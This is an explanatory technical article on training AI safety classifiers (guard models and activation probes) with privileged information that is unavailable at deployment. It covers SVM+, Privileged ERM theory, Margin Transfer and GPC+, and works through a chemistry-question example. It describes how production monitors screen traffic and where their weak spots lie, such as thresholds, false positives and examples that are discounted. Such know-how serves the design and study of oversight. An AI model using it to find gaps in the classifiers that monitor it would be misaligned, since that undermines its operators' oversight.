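# Training AI safety classifiers on information they will not have when deployed

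## What trainers know that a deployed classifier does not

A safety classifier is a model that labels an AI system's inputs, outputs or actions as harmful or acceptable. A company that offers a chatbot runs one alongside the language model that writes the answers. The classifier scores each incoming question or outgoing answer, and the company blocks any that score above a threshold. If the system is an agent that runs commands and sends messages on a user's behalf, the classifier scores each action the agent proposes.

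The people who train a classifier usually have more information about a training example than the classifier will have about any new case. They may have an expert's opinion of it, know how the conversation ended, or have written the example themselves to illustrate a rule. In *A new learning paradigm*, Vapnik and Vashist (2009) named the problem of using such knowledge "learning using privileged information", replacing the earlier term "learning using hidden information". They had in mind the explanations, comments and comparisons that a human teacher adds to an example.

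### Guard models and activation probes

The two main forms of safety classifier for language models are guard models and smaller text classifiers. A guard model is a language model fine-tuned (trained further) to read a message and a list of hazards, then return a verdict and the categories violated. Current open guard models have 1 to 9 billion parameters, according to *A Reproducible, License-Aware Distillation Recipe for CPU-Deployable Safety Classification* (da Cruz Filho, Neves and colleagues, 2026). They need graphics processors, and on an ordinary processor they take seconds per request. A much smaller text classifier that the same team trained took about 24 milliseconds.

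An activation probe is smaller still. A language model turns each token (a word or piece of a word) into long lists of numbers called activations, and the probe computes a harm score from them. The chatbot computes its activations anyway, so the probe adds only its own arithmetic. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026), a paper from Anthropic, estimates that a linear probe on every layer of a 27-billion-parameter model needs about 377,000 operations per token. A separate guard model with 4 billion parameters needs about 8 billion operations per token, some 20,000 times as many.

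Such savings matter because the operator has to screen all traffic. Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026), in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, point out that monitoring every interaction with a second, comparably capable language model could double the cost of the service. Operators therefore send only some traffic to their more expensive models. In Anthropic's system, a probe scores every exchange and passes about 5.5% of traffic to a guard model. OpenAI, according to *Exstill* (2026), uses small, fast classifiers to choose what its slower Safety Reasoner assesses, and sometimes runs the Reasoner in the background so that users do not wait.

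Speed and cost limit how much computation a deployed classifier can use. Privacy can limit it too, because some organisations cannot send their users' messages to an outside server and must run the classifier on whatever hardware they own. Privacy and timing also limit what information the classifier receives. Few operators would let it look up who a user is or what that person does for a living, and a classifier that can stop an answer halfway has to score it before the rest has been generated.

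### The notation, and a chemistry question

Let x stand for the deployment input, meaning everything the classifier receives in use. Let y be the label, +1 for harmful and −1 for acceptable, and let x* be the privileged information, which exists for training examples only. The training set is then a list of n triples

$$(x_1, x_1^*, y_1), \ldots, (x_n, x_n^*, y_n),$$

and the deployed classifier is a function f(x). Vapnik and Izmailov (2015), in *Learning Using Privileged Information*, set the problem up this way and keep the goal of ordinary machine learning: the f that errs least often on new cases. One of their illustrations is a biopsy. The image is x, the diagnosis is y, and the pathologist's written report is x*. Surgeons in the middle of an operation cannot wait for a report, so they need a classifier that works from the image. The privileged report can change how training arrives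 at f, as Bokov, Schmitt and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying the Value of Privileged Information Using a PAC-Bayesian Approach*, put the point, but it cannot change what f may use afterwards.

In a safety example, a user asks a chatbot how much of a certain compound makes a person seriously ill and how long the symptoms take to appear. A toxicology student preparing for an exam and a poisoner might ask this in exactly the same words. For training, an expert has looked into the case and attached a note on the user's intent, either "exam revision" or "means to harm a relative". The question is x, and the note is x*, which the classifier does not have when deployed.

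Operators face this difficulty with nuclear questions, for example. Axios' *Anthropic, DOE team up to spot dangerous nuclear chats* (2025) describes how hard it can be to tell from a chat whether the user is a legitimate researcher or a would-be bomb-maker.

Suppose the training set holds 100 identical copies of the chemistry question, and the notes show that two came from poisoners. A function of x has to give all 100 the same score, and the most accurate probability of harm it can give is 0.02, however the trainers use the notes. The notes might still help with the thousands of questions that are worded a little differently, if intent affects the wording and the trainers have too few examples to learn how from the labels alone.

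### Kinds of privileged information

Safety work supplies at least six kinds of x*.

- Expert verdicts. Anthropic built a classifier for conversations about nuclear weapons with the US National Nuclear Security Administration. According to FedScoop's *Anthropic developing a new tool to detect concerning AI talk*, the agency drew up a list of risk indicators and then checked the classifier's verdicts on synthetic test prompts. The partners used more than 300 invented prompts in place of real users' chats, to protect privacy.
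- Annotators' reasons and confidence. An annotator may mark the chemistry question harmful, add "asks about delay", and admit to being unsure. Sharoni and Sabato (2023), in *On the Capacity Limits of Privileged ERM*, give the case of labels from crowd workers, where the trainer has some evidence of how reliable each label is.
- Reasoning traces, the written steps a language model produces before its verdict. The corpus in *Robust and Efficient Guardrails with Latent Reasoning* (2026) joins each prompt and response to a step-by-step rationale as well as to the final labels.
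- The instructions behind a synthetic example. Kramár and colleagues trained on artificial conversations about computer security that resemble a slowly escalating attack but never become one. Whoever ordered such a conversation knew from the start that it would stay harmless.
- The rest of the conversation. Cunningham and colleagues label whole exchanges, while their probe has to give a score at every token as the answer appears.
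- The outcome of an agent's action. A classifier must score a command before the agent runs it, and the log shows only later that the command wiped a customer's files. Security engineers have long had after-the-fact evidence of this sort: Berkay Celik, McDaniel and colleagues (2018), in *Detection under privileged information*, trained detectors with forensic data that would be unavailable at runtime.

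These kinds differ in how much f can learn to infer from x. A model that has read only x can write a reasoning trace about x, so the trace contains no new fact about the case. It is privileged because producing it takes time and tokens, and a classifier with enough capacity could in principle reach the same verdict directly from x. The outcome of a command, or an expert's knowledge of who was asking, is a fact from outside x, and a classifier can recover it only to the extent that x predicts it. The note on the chemistry question could be of either kind. If the expert inferred intent from the phrasing, a classifier could learn to do the same, but if the expert had seen the asker's other messages, x may not contain enough information to infer the intent.

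### Four ways into training

Ordinary training ignores x* and looks for the f that minimises the total loss

$$\sum_{i=1}^{n} \ell\big(f(x_i), y_i\big),$$

where the loss ℓ is a penalty for disagreement between the score and the label. Privileged information can enter this sum in four places.

Trainers can use this extra information to correct the label y. *DT-Guard* (Liu, Miao et al., 2026), which introduces a guard model of the same name, collected about 1.9 million examples from existing safety datasets and had a large language model reason about each one and relabel it. It kept the examples whose new label matched the old one and ran the model three more times on the rest. If all three runs agreed on a correction, human experts confirmed or rejected it. If the runs split, the example was labeled "borderline". About 1.1 million examples remained.

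It can become something extra for the model to predict. The training sum then has a second term,

$$\sum_{i=1}^{n} \Big[\ell\big(f(x_i), y_i\big) + \lambda\, m\big(g(x_i), x_i^*\big)\Big],$$

where g is a second output of the same network, m measures how far that output lies from x*, and λ sets how much the second task matters. DT-Guard has to name the asker's intent (normal, risky or attack) and the category of risk before it gives its verdict, and on part of the data it also learns to write out the reasoning. In use it still outputs intent and category but skips the reasoning. For the chemistry question, this route would train the model to guess from the wording what the expert's note says. The hope is that features useful for guessing the note are useful for the verdict as well.

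Trainers can give the extra information to a teacher model. They first build a teacher t(x, x*) that reads both the question x and the extra information x*, then train a student f(x) to reproduce the teacher's probabilities instead of the bare labels. Bokov and colleagues list this method, generalized distillation, among the main descendants of the 2009 idea of learning with privileged information. *Efficient Safety Guardrails through Latent Dual-Hypothesis Reasoning with On-Demand Trace Reconstruction* (2026) describes a related method, in which a guard model is trained with a teacher that writes out its reasoning and is removed after training. Much distillation involves no privileged input. For example, da Cruz Filho and colleagues used an 8-billion-parameter guard model to label roughly 97,000 prompts for their small students. That teacher had more computing power than the students but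 read the same prompts.

Finally, x* can set how much each example counts:

$$\sum_{i=1}^{n} w(x_i^*)\,\ell\big(f(x_i), y_i\big).$$

If two annotators disagreed on the chemistry question, the trainer may give it half the weight of an undisputed one, or none. Sharoni and Sabato study the all-or-nothing version, in which a function of x* determines which examples are ignored in training. *Learning to Transfer Privileged Information* (2014) uses x* to sort training examples into easy and hard, and SVM+, the best-known algorithm in the field, does roughly the same. Lapin, Hein and Schiele (2014), in *Learning Using Privileged Information*, argue that a trainer with plenty of spare labelled data can learn the weights from that data instead of from x* and outperform SVM+.

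Unlike using x* for extra predictions, teachers or weights, using it to correct labels needs no special algorithm. Once an expert's note has led the trainer to change a wrong −1 to a +1, the trainer can discard the note and use any standard method on the ordinary pairs (x, y). Nobody disputes that correct labels are better than wrong ones, but it is an open question whether the other uses of x* still help once the labels are as good as x* can make them. An experiment cannot answer this if it gives one classifier expert notes and corrected labels and the other neither, because both need the same labels for a fair comparison.

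### Measuring a safety classifier

Comparisons of this sort depend on the measure. The true positive rate, or recall, is the share of harmful cases that the classifier flags. The false positive rate is the share of harmless cases that it flags. Precision is the share of flagged cases that really are harmful, and F1 combines precision and recall into one number between 0 and 1:

$$F_1 = \frac{2 \times \text{precision} \times \text{recall}}{\text{precision} + \text{recall}}.$$

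Papers on guard models mostly report F1. Liu and colleagues, for example, report an average F1 of 0.886 for DT-Guard over ten benchmarks of user prompts. But F1 depends on the share of harmful cases in the test set. On a test set of 1,000 harmful and 1,000 harmless messages, a classifier with 90% recall and a 1% false positive rate catches 900 harmful messages and raises 10 false alarms, for an F1 of 0.94. On a day of traffic with 100 harmful messages and 1,000,000 harmless ones, the same classifier catches 90 and raises 10,000 false alarms. More than 99% of its flags are then wrong, and its F1 drops to about 0.02.

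Recall at 1% false positives does not depend on the proportion of harmful messages. The tester raises the threshold until the classifier flags at most 1% of harmless cases, then reports the share of harmful cases it still catches. This threshold is near one an operator might choose, though in practice operators allow fewer false positives. Cunningham and colleagues set most of their thresholds so that classifiers refuse 0.1% of a public collection of chatbot conversations, and their final system flagged 0.05% of real traffic over a month.

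A false positive rate also depends on which harmless messages the tester picked. Kramár and colleagues prompted Gemini 2.5 Flash to act as a classifier, and it flagged 0.3% of short everyday prompts but 14% of harmless security questions that resemble attacks. The toxicology student belongs with the second group, and operators do not always give that student's interests high priority. When Kramár and colleagues chose thresholds for their probes, they gave a weight of 50 to the error rate on everyday traffic, 5 to the rate of missed attacks, and 2 to the rate of false alarms on harmless messages that resemble attacks.

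## Theory: why extra information could reduce the examples needed

The theory of privileged information grew out of the support vector machine (SVM), a classifier that gives each input the score

$$f(x) = w \cdot x + b,$$

where x is a list of numbers describing the message, w is a list of weights and b is an offset. A positive score means harmful. Since y is +1 or −1, the classifier is right about an example whenever y f(x) is above zero, but an SVM asks for more than that. It demands that y f(x) be at least 1 on every training example, which keeps each example at a distance of at least 1/‖w‖ from the boundary where the score is zero. This clearance is the margin. Of all the classifiers that meet the demand, the SVM picks the one with the smallest weights, and so the widest margin.

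Often no classifier can meet it. If the 100 identical copies of the chemistry question get a score of −1, the students' 98 copies satisfy the demand. For the two poisoners' copies y f(x) is then −1, which is 2 short of what the SVM asks. That shortfall is the slack:

$$\xi_i = \max\big(0,\; 1 - y_i f(x_i)\big).$$

Slack is zero for an example that clears the margin, between 0 and 1 for one on the right side but too close to the boundary, and above 1 for one on the wrong side. When classes overlap, the SVM minimises

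$$\tfrac{1}{2}\|w\|^2 + C\sum_{i=1}^{n}\xi_i \quad\text{subject to}\quad y_i f(x_i) \ge 1-\xi_i,\;\; \xi_i \ge 0,$$

with C as the price of a unit of slack.

### What an oracle would save

Learning is much slower when the two classes overlap. If some candidate rule separates them perfectly, the bound on the learner's error after n examples falls like 1/n. Otherwise, the bound on its excess error over the best candidate rule falls like 1/√n.

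Vapnik and Vashist's explanation, as Vapnik and Izmailov restate it, is a count of unknowns. With separable classes, the SVM uses n examples to estimate N weights. With overlapping classes it has to estimate N weights and n slacks, so the unknowns outnumber the examples however many examples the trainer collects. Vapnik and Izmailov call this explanation a guess, and they support it with a thought experiment. Suppose an oracle tells the learner the slack ξ⁰ that the best rule f⁰ would have on each training example. The learner then needs only to find some f with

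$$y_i f(x_i) \ge 1 - \xi_i^0 \quad\text{for every } i,$$

and with probability at least 1 − η its error satisfies

$$\text{error}(\hat f) \;\le\; \text{error}(f^0) + O^*\!\left(\frac{d + \ln(1/\eta)}{n}\right),$$

where O* hides constants and logarithms. The fast rate is back, although the classes still overlap.

The d in this bound is the capacity of the set of candidate rules, also called its Vapnik–Chervonenkis or VC dimension. It is the largest number of examples that the rules in the set can label in every possible way. For example, rules that cut a line at one point and call everything to the right harmful have capacity 1. They can label a single example either way, but they cannot call the left one of two examples harmful and the right one acceptable. Linear classifiers with N weights and an offset have capacity N + 1. If a set can produce every pattern of labels on the training examples,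 some rule in it will fit them whatever their labels are, so a good fit is not evidence that the rule will label new examples correctly.

Ignoring constants and capacity, a learner needs about 100 examples to get within 0.01 of the best rule's error at the fast rate (1/100 = 0.01) and about 10,000 at the slow rate (1/√10,000 = 0.01). Vapnik and Izmailov give 320 examples for the fast rate and 100,000 for the slow rate, which corresponds to an excess error of about 0.003.

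Suppose one rule errs on 20% of cases and another on 21%, mostly different ones. A learner without the oracle must compare their error rates on the training set, and each rate fluctuates by about 4 percentage points with 100 examples and 0.4 points with 10,000. A learner with the oracle can eliminate the worse rule after finding a single training example that it gets wrong and the better rule gets right. Such examples make up at least 1% of all cases, so on average at least one appears in every 100 examples.

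However, the oracle provides a lot of information. If you know an example's label and whether the best rule gets it right, you also know the best rule's answer. The oracle also does not improve the best rule itself, which still misses the two poisoners.

### SVM+

No real teacher knows the slacks. SVM+ therefore estimates them from the privileged information, using a correcting function φ(x*) = w*·x* + b*. In the form that Pechyony and Vapnik, in *On the Theory of Learning with Privileged Information* (2010), give for classification, the learner solves

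$$\min_{w,\,b,\,w^*,\,b^*}\;\; \tfrac{1}{2}\|w\|^2 + \tfrac{\gamma}{2}\|w^*\|^2 + C\sum_{i=1}^{n}\big(w^*\!\cdot x_i^* + b^*\big)$$

subject, for every i, to

$$y_i(w\cdot x_i + b) \;\ge\; 1 - (w^*\!\cdot x_i^* + b^*), \qquad w^*\!\cdot x_i^* + b^* \;\ge\; 0.$$

The term ½‖w‖² favours a wide margin, as before. The next term keeps the correcting function's weights w* small, and a larger γ restricts φ to simpler functions. The sum is the total slack that φ assigns, weighted by C. Without this term, the learner could satisfy the constraints by giving every example enough slack. The first constraint requires the classifier to reach the margin on each example, less the slack φ assigns to it, and the second prevents negative slack. Because φ replaces the n separate slacks, the unknowns are now the two sets of weights and two offsets, and their number stays the same as the training set grows. After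 training, the trainer discards w* and b* and deploys f.

In the chemistry example, let x* be 1 if the expert's note describes a poisoner whose wording does not reveal his intent, and 0 for everyone else. Setting w* = 2 and b* = 0 then gives a slack of 2 for the two copies of the question from such poisoners and 0 for every other example. The classifier can score the chemistry question at −1, but it still has to catch every poisoner whose wording does reveal his intent.

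A note that recorded only intent could do harm, because the correcting function would have to treat all poisoners alike and give each a slack of 2. A classifier with zero weights that scored every message at −1 would then satisfy all the constraints. So x* has to carry information about difficulty. This is the shared-difficulty assumption, and it can fail.

Even when x* is informative, replacing the oracle with a real teacher weakens the guarantee. Vapnik and Vashist's bound for this case has two terms. The first is of order (d + d*)/n, where d* is the capacity of the set of correcting functions. The second is the share of new cases on which the learned correcting function would permit an error. The learner has to estimate that function from the same n examples, and in standard situations this share approaches its best value only at the rate √(d*/n). A well-chosen privileged space can speed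 up this convergence. Vapnik and Izmailov guess, without proof, that a sufficiently intelligent teacher can find such a space.

### Conditions for the fast rate

Pechyony and Vapnik worked out sufficient conditions. They studied a simplified relative of SVM+ called privileged empirical risk minimisation, or Privileged ERM. (Ordinary ERM picks the rule with the smallest total loss on the training set.) Privileged ERM picks f and φ together to minimise the sum over training examples of

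$$\frac{1}{C}\,\ell^*\big(\varphi(x^*), y\big) + \Big[\ell\big(f(x), y\big) - \ell^*\big(\varphi(x^*), y\big)\Big]_+,$$

where [t]₊ is t if t is positive and 0 otherwise. The loss of φ acts as a budget for the loss of f. The first part charges for the size of the budget and the second for any overspending. Here C sets how expensive overspending is compared with a larger budget.

Their theorem bounds R(f̂), the expected loss of the classifier this procedure finds. With probability at least 1 − δ,

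$$R(\hat f) \;\le\; R(f^0) + \frac{C K D}{n}\left(V \ln\frac{n}{V D^2} + \ln\frac{1}{\delta}\right),$$

where K is a constant and V is the capacity of the combined losses. The number D measures how misleading the near-best candidates are. It is large if some pair of f and φ has almost the lowest expected loss yet behaves very differently from the best pair, because random variation in the data can then easily promote the wrong one.

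The bound requires C to exceed a certain threshold and n to exceed V D². It also rests on three assumptions:

- For at least one correcting function, some classifier stays within budget on every possible example.
- Some correcting function matches the best classifier's loss exactly, again on every possible example.
- Any correcting function that sets a smaller total budget than this one leads to overspending by at least some fixed average amount.

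Pechyony and Vapnik describe the first condition as unrestrictive and the third as technical. The second is very demanding because the privileged information must show exactly where the best classifier will fail. If this condition does not hold, the bound still shrinks at the rate 1/n, but towards the loss of a correcting function rather than that of the best classifier, so the guarantee may be poor even with a lot of data.

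The paper also constructs a case in which privileged information provably helps. Four points lie on a line, and each candidate rule cuts the line once. The best rule has an error of 1/4 − 2ε and a rival has 1/4 + ε, so a small ε makes them hard to tell apart. Ordinary ERM learns at the slow rate until n reaches about 1/(18ε²), or roughly 55,000 examples for ε = 0.001. The teacher supplies a second set of four points, arranged so that no correcting function divides them the way the rival divides the first four. Any correcting function that allows the rival's errors therefore has an error of at least 1/2, and Privileged ERM learns at the fast rate from 12 examples, whatever ε is. The example proves that such a teacher is possible, but it does not show how often real annotations have this structure. Pechyony and Vapnik left the corresponding analysis of SVM+ to later work.

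*Ordering as privileged information* (Vacek, 2018) uses a different method to show that an ordering of the examples can also speed up learning. The learner considers only classifiers whose scores roughly agree with a given order, for instance from plainly harmless to plainly harmful. The bound on excess error can then fall at first like n^(−3/4). At that rate, reaching an excess of 0.01 would take about 460 examples, again ignoring constants. Once the bound reaches a level set by how badly the ordering fits the classifiers, it slows to the usual rate. Vacek also could not reproduce the published results of an early SVM+ experiment on a synthetic time series, for either SVM+ or the plain SVM. He suspected that the series had been generated differently.

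### Similarity control and knowledge transfer

By 2015 Vapnik and Izmailov had a second explanation of what SVM+ does. An SVM's solution depends on its training inputs only through a table of how similar each pair of inputs is. SVM+ adds another table of how similar the examples' privileged descriptions are, so a teacher can correct the learner's measure of which examples are alike. For example, two messages that share most of their words may have very different expert notes.

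They also proposed a looser version, SVMΔ+, in which each example can have slack beyond the amount set by the correcting function. This extra slack is penalized at (1 + Δ)C per unit instead of C. When Δ = 0, both kinds of slack carry the same penalty, and the method reduces to an ordinary SVM. As Δ approaches infinity, the method becomes SVM+. A trainer who only partly trusts the expert notes can choose a value in between.

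Their other proposal, knowledge transfer, does not use slack. The trainer first learns a classifier that reads only x* and breaks that classifier into a few components. The trainer then fits a separate function for each component to predict its value from x. These predictions become new input features for the deployed classifier, which can compute them because they need only x. In the simplest version, the components are the privileged features themselves, so x* becomes something extra to predict.

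Vapnik and Izmailov tried the simple version on aerial video, where the task was to decide whether a picture of terrain contained a target. A wide-view, low-resolution camera supplied 15 features for x, and a narrow-view, high-resolution camera supplied 116 for x*. They trained on 64 to 192 pictures, drawing 50 random training sets of each size. At 192 pictures, transfer closed almost 70% of the gap in errors between an SVM that used x and one that used x*. The SVM with transferred features still made twice as many errors as the one with the high-resolution features. They did not test SVM+, so the results don't show whether it or transfer makes better use of the same information.

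Transfer should help only if the components are easier to learn from x than the final verdict is. Vapnik and Izmailov expect no improvement from a linear classifier on x*, because its only component is its own score, and predicting that score from x is in general as hard as the original problem. They also expect the benefit to grow with the ratio d/d*, because their ideal teacher uses a specialised vocabulary in which a simple rule is enough. For example, a pathologist's report can mention one type of cell invading another, while a classifier of raw pixels must search a far richer set of rules.

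### The correction to the capacity result

Pechyony and Vapnik's final bound relied on a lemma stating that the capacity of the combined losses equals the capacity of the classifiers' losses plus that of the correcting functions' losses. Sharoni and Sabato showed that the lemma is false and traced the mistake to quantifiers in the wrong order in its proof.

They work with the version of Privileged ERM in which φ(x*) = 1 means that training ignores the example. The loss is 1 if f gets the example wrong or φ ignores it, and 0 otherwise, so the learner gains nothing by ignoring an example it could have classified correctly. Their smallest counterexample has three training examples, all with the label 0 (Sharoni and Sabato use 0 and 1 as labels). There are four classifiers, whose outputs on the three examples are 000, 001, 100 and 110, and four correcting functions, with outputs 000, 001, 010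 and 101. Each set has a capacity of 1, because on every pair of examples at least one of the four possible patterns is missing. Together, however, they can produce all eight patterns of loss:

| Loss on the three examples | Output of f | Output of φ |
|---|---|---|
| 000 | 000 | 000 |
| 001 | 001 | 000 |
| 100 | 100 | 000 |
| 110 | 110 | 000 |
| 010 | 000 | 010 |
| 101 | 000 | 101 |
| 011 | 001 | 010 |
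| 111 | 110 | 001 |

The combined capacity is therefore 3, whereas the lemma gives 2. Sharoni and Sabato join copies of this construction to get two sets of capacity d with a combined capacity of 3d, for any d. They also prove that the combined capacity is at most about 13.77(d + d* + 1). The 1/n rate can still hold after a correction of this size, because increasing the capacity by a constant factor worsens the bound by a constant factor.

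Their more consequential result concerns what anyone can promise without Pechyony and Vapnik's assumptions. For n examples and a failure probability δ, define

$$R_f(d) = \frac{8d\ln(n+1) + 4\ln(4/\delta)}{n}, \qquad R_s(e, d) = \sqrt{e\,R_f(d)}.$$

If ordinary ERM ends with a training error of e, its error on new cases is, with probability at least 1 − δ, at most

$$B_{\text{ERM}} = e + R_s(e, d) + R_f(d).$$

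For Privileged ERM, let e_ig be the share of training examples it ignores and e_u the share it keeps but still gets wrong. With probability at least 1 − 2δ, its error is at most

$$B_{\text{PR}} = e_{ig} + e_u + R_s(e_{ig}, d^*) + R_s(e_u, d_a) + R_f(d^*) + R_f(d_a),$$

where d_a is the capacity of the losses on examples that φ does not ignore, and is at least d + d* − 2.

The sum of e_ig and e_u is never smaller than e, so any improvement has to come from the remaining terms. In the best case φ ignores exactly the examples that the classifiers cannot get right. The large slow term then depends on d* instead of d, which is a gain if d* is the smaller. But Sharoni and Sabato prove that, for fixed δ, B_PR can be as low as B_ERM only if

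$$d^* \le 2.25\,d + o(1),$$

where the o(1) term vanishes as the capacities or the number of examples grow. This is a necessary condition. The sufficient condition they give is stricter: it requires d* to be no larger than d, and it never holds when e is zero, since ordinary ERM is then already learning at the fast rate.

Privileged ERM's guarantee depends heavily on d*. For example, with a million examples, d = 100, δ = 0.05, a training error of 10%, and a φ that ignores exactly the right tenth of the data, ordinary ERM guarantees an error of at most 14.4%. Privileged ERM guarantees at most 12.0% when d* = 5 and d_a is the smallest the theory allows, but no better than 23.5% when d* = 300.

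These comparisons are between worst-case upper bounds, and a learner can do much better than its bound. Sharoni and Sabato do show that the usual worst-case estimate cannot be improved in general for functions that choose which examples to ignore, but they note that their result covers only one family of methods and a loss that just counts errors. SVM+ minimises a smoother loss, and privileged information might help there by identifying outliers that would otherwise distort the classifier. Bokov and colleagues similarly object that each of the theory's guarantees applies only to a particular algorithm, and they propose an analysis that does not depend on the algorithm.

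### Why reasoning traces are an unfavourable case

None of these theorems is specifically about reasoning traces, so applying them to traces is an inference. Capacity is a property of the set of correcting functions, and a set that makes full use of a trace has to be large because traces can differ in so many ways. For example, if φ is a linear function of which of 10,000 words occur in the trace, the set of such functions has a capacity of 10,001. Activation probes with 4,000 weights have a capacity of 4,001, which puts the ceiling for d* at about 9,000, so even this linear φ exceeds it. Using a language model that reads the whole trace as the correcting function would probably exceed it by much more.

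The trainer can reduce d* by summarising the trace in a few numbers, for example whether repeated runs of the model reached the same verdict. Such a summary fits the theory much better but discards most of what the trace contains.

When the student is a guard model, d is so large that the ceiling is unlikely to matter, but the guarantees become uninformative. For a capacity of one million, R_f(d) alone stays above 1 until the training set reaches about 150 million examples, and an error rate can't exceed 1 anyway. Liu and colleagues trained DT-Guard on about 1.1 million examples. The bounds also don't cover their method, which uses traces to teach the model to write out its reasoning rather than to decide how much slack to allow.

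## The assumption that the same examples are hard in both kinds of data

SVM+ and its relatives rely on the privileged data, x*, to identify which examples are hard. *Learning to Rank Using Privileged Information* (Sharmanska, Quadrianto and Lampert, 2013) argues, for image recognition, that if the privileged data is "similarly informative" about the task, then the examples that are easy or hard to classify from it will also be easy or hard to classify from the original data.

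To make this precise, let f⁰ be the best classifier that reads x, and h⁰ the best classifier that reads only x*. Their margins on example i are

$$m_i = y_i f^0(x_i), \qquad m_i^* = y_i h^0(x_i^*),$$

and a small or negative margin marks a hard example. The shared-difficulty assumption holds to the extent that, among examples with the same label, sorting by m* gives the same order as sorting by m.

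SVM+ needs only a weaker assumption, that some simple function of x* predicts the slack. In the earlier chemistry example, x* was 1 for poisoners whose wording does not reveal their intent. Knowing x* makes these cases trivial for h⁰, but they remain hopeless for f⁰, so the two difficulty orders disagree. SVM+ can still use x* because it predicts which examples will have large slack.

The condition "similarly informative" is awkward because trainers pay for expert notes to get information that the text lacks. The more information the notes add, the less reason there is to expect the same examples to be hard in both kinds of data.

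### Where each method relies on it

Margin Transfer, from *Learning to Transfer Privileged Information*, relies on the strict version. It has two steps.

1. Train an ordinary SVM, f*, on the privileged features and the labels. For each training example compute ρᵢ = max(yᵢ f*(xᵢ*), ε), where ε is a small positive number (0.1 in the experiments).
2. Train a second SVM on x, but ask for a margin of ρᵢ on example i instead of 1:

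$$\min_{w,\,\xi}\;\tfrac{1}{2}\|w\|^2 + C\sum_{i=1}^{n}\xi_i \quad\text{subject to}\quad y_i\, w\cdot x_i \ge \rho_i - \xi_i,\;\; \xi_i \ge 0.$$

If f* gives one example a margin of 8 and another a margin of −5, their target margins in the second step are 8 and 0.1.

The 2013 method, Rank Transfer, does the same with pairs. For each pair of examples in which i has the higher label, it computes ρᵢⱼ = f*(xᵢ*) − f*(xⱼ*) and then imposes the constraint w·(xᵢ − xⱼ) ≥ ρᵢⱼ − ξᵢⱼ. It discards every pair that f* ranks in the wrong order.

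Margin Transfer is less drastic. The loss on an example is C·max(0, ρᵢ − yᵢ w·xᵢ), so the example pulls on the boundary until yᵢ w·xᵢ reaches ρᵢ. While the example is misclassified, it pulls as strongly as it would in an ordinary SVM, however small its ρᵢ. The paper says the optimiser ignores hard examples, which is true of the pairs Rank Transfer discards but overstates the effect of Margin Transfer.

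Sharmanska and colleagues justify discarding pairs by arguing that a pair f* cannot rank from the privileged data will also be impossible to rank from the "presumably weaker" original data. This gives no reason to think that an example that is easy from x* is also easy from x, which is the other half of the assumption. Both methods require the largest margins on the examples that are easy from x*.

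Hernández-Lobato, Sharmanska and colleagues (2014), in *Mind the Nuisance*, use x* to set how noisy each label is. Their starting point is a Gaussian process classifier, which treats the scoring function f as unknown, favours smooth functions, and outputs a probability. In their version, called GPC+, the probability of a harmful label on a training example is

$$P(y_i = +1) = \Phi\!\left(\frac{f(x_i)}{\sqrt{\exp(g(x_i^*))}}\right),$$

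where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution and exp(g(x*)) is the variance of the noise. For an example with a score of 1, a variance of 0.5 gives a probability of 0.92 and a variance of 5 gives 0.67. (The paper prints 0.98 and 0.58, which would be correct if 0.5 and 5 were standard deviations.) If the label turns out to be "acceptable", the penalty, measured as the negative logarithm of the probability, is 2.5 in the first case and 1.1 in the second. A noisy label therefore moves f less.

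Training estimates f and g together, so g becomes large for the kinds of note that accompany labels f keeps predicting incorrectly. GPC+ never has to classify anything from x* alone and, like SVM+, needs only the looser version of the assumption. There are no notes at deployment, so GPC+ applies the same noise to every case.

What SVM+ does with hard examples is less obvious. *Learning to Transfer Privileged Information* groups it with Margin Transfer as a method that concentrates on easy examples. Lapin and colleagues proved something close to the opposite. Any boundary that SVM+ finds is also the boundary of a weighted SVM, with weights cᵢ that satisfy

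$$\frac{\sum_i c_i \xi_i}{\sum_i c_i} \;\ge\; \frac{1}{n}\sum_i \xi_i.$$

The weighted average of the slack is at least as large as the plain average, so the weights lean towards hard examples. This is because slack that varies from note to note requires larger weights w* in the correcting function, and SVM+ penalises those as well as the slack. SVM+ still lets a hard example fall short of the margin, but the penalty for above-average slack tends to be more than C per unit, so SVM+ puts more emphasis on avoiding it than an ordinary SVM would.

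### Four combinations

The table gives a safety example for each combination of easy and hard. All four messages have the label "harmful".

| | Easy from the text | Hard from the text |
|---|---|---|
| Easy from the note | A user asks how to poison a housemate without a doctor noticing. Note: "plans to kill". | The chemistry question, worded as a student would word it. Note: "means to harm a relative". |
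| Hard from the note | A user asks for working ransomware to use on a hospital. Note: "not my field, unsure". | A novelist asks for a poisoning scene with realistic doses. Note: "could be either". |

Margin Transfer requires a large margin for the housemate message, and the text contains enough information to achieve it, so the boundary moves well away from messages like this one. An ordinary SVM would probably have classified the message correctly too, so the gain is mostly in confidence.

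The method requires a margin of only 0.1 for the novelist's message. As the method's designers intended, the classifier does not have to distort its boundary to put a doubtful case firmly on one side, and it can use its limited capacity on other examples.

Margin Transfer goes wrong on the chemistry question. The poisoner's note is explicit, so ρ is large, but the text of the question is identical to the students'. Suppose the students' copies have a score of −1, the poisoner's note gives ρ = 3, and the poisoner's copy differs only in one misspelled word. An ordinary SVM would need to give that misspelling a weight of 2 to raise the poisoner's copy from −1 to the usual margin of 1. Margin Transfer needs a weight of 4 to reach 3. With the other weights fixed and C at 4 or more, the optimiser assigns that weight, and the deployed classifier then adds 4 to the score of anyone who makes the same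 spelling mistake. If nothing distinguishes the copies, the two sets of labels push their shared score in opposite directions, and the poisoner's label keeps pushing past the usual margin of 1 until the score reaches ρ.

SVM+ fails differently on this example: because the note records only intent, poisoners whose wording gives them away get the same slack.

The ransomware request is clearly worded, but the annotator didn't know enough to judge it. Margin Transfer requires a margin of only 0.1, so the example stops influencing training once the classifier gets it barely right. The classifier may then misclassify a message that makes the same request a little less plainly. Rank Transfer may discard many of the example's pairs. GPC+ treats the example's label as noisy if other "unsure" notes accompanied labels that were hard for f to fit. Losing one such example matters little, but annotators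 tend to be unsure about whole subjects. If none of them knows much about malware, these methods discount the malware examples as a group, including the ones any classifier could have learned from.

### Three reasons an example is hard

Whether difficulty carries over from x* to x depends on its cause.

Some cases remain ambiguous even with full information. Competent people who know everything relevant about the novelist's request may still disagree about whether to answer it, so such an example should be hard to classify from either the note or the text. DT-Guard's "borderline" label is meant to mark these cases.

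Other cases are hard because the deployment input lacks a fact, as with the chemistry question. There is no reason to expect these cases to be hard in x* as well, since x* is collected to supply the missing fact. An example can also be harder in x* than in the deployment input, because a three-word note omits most of what the message contains.

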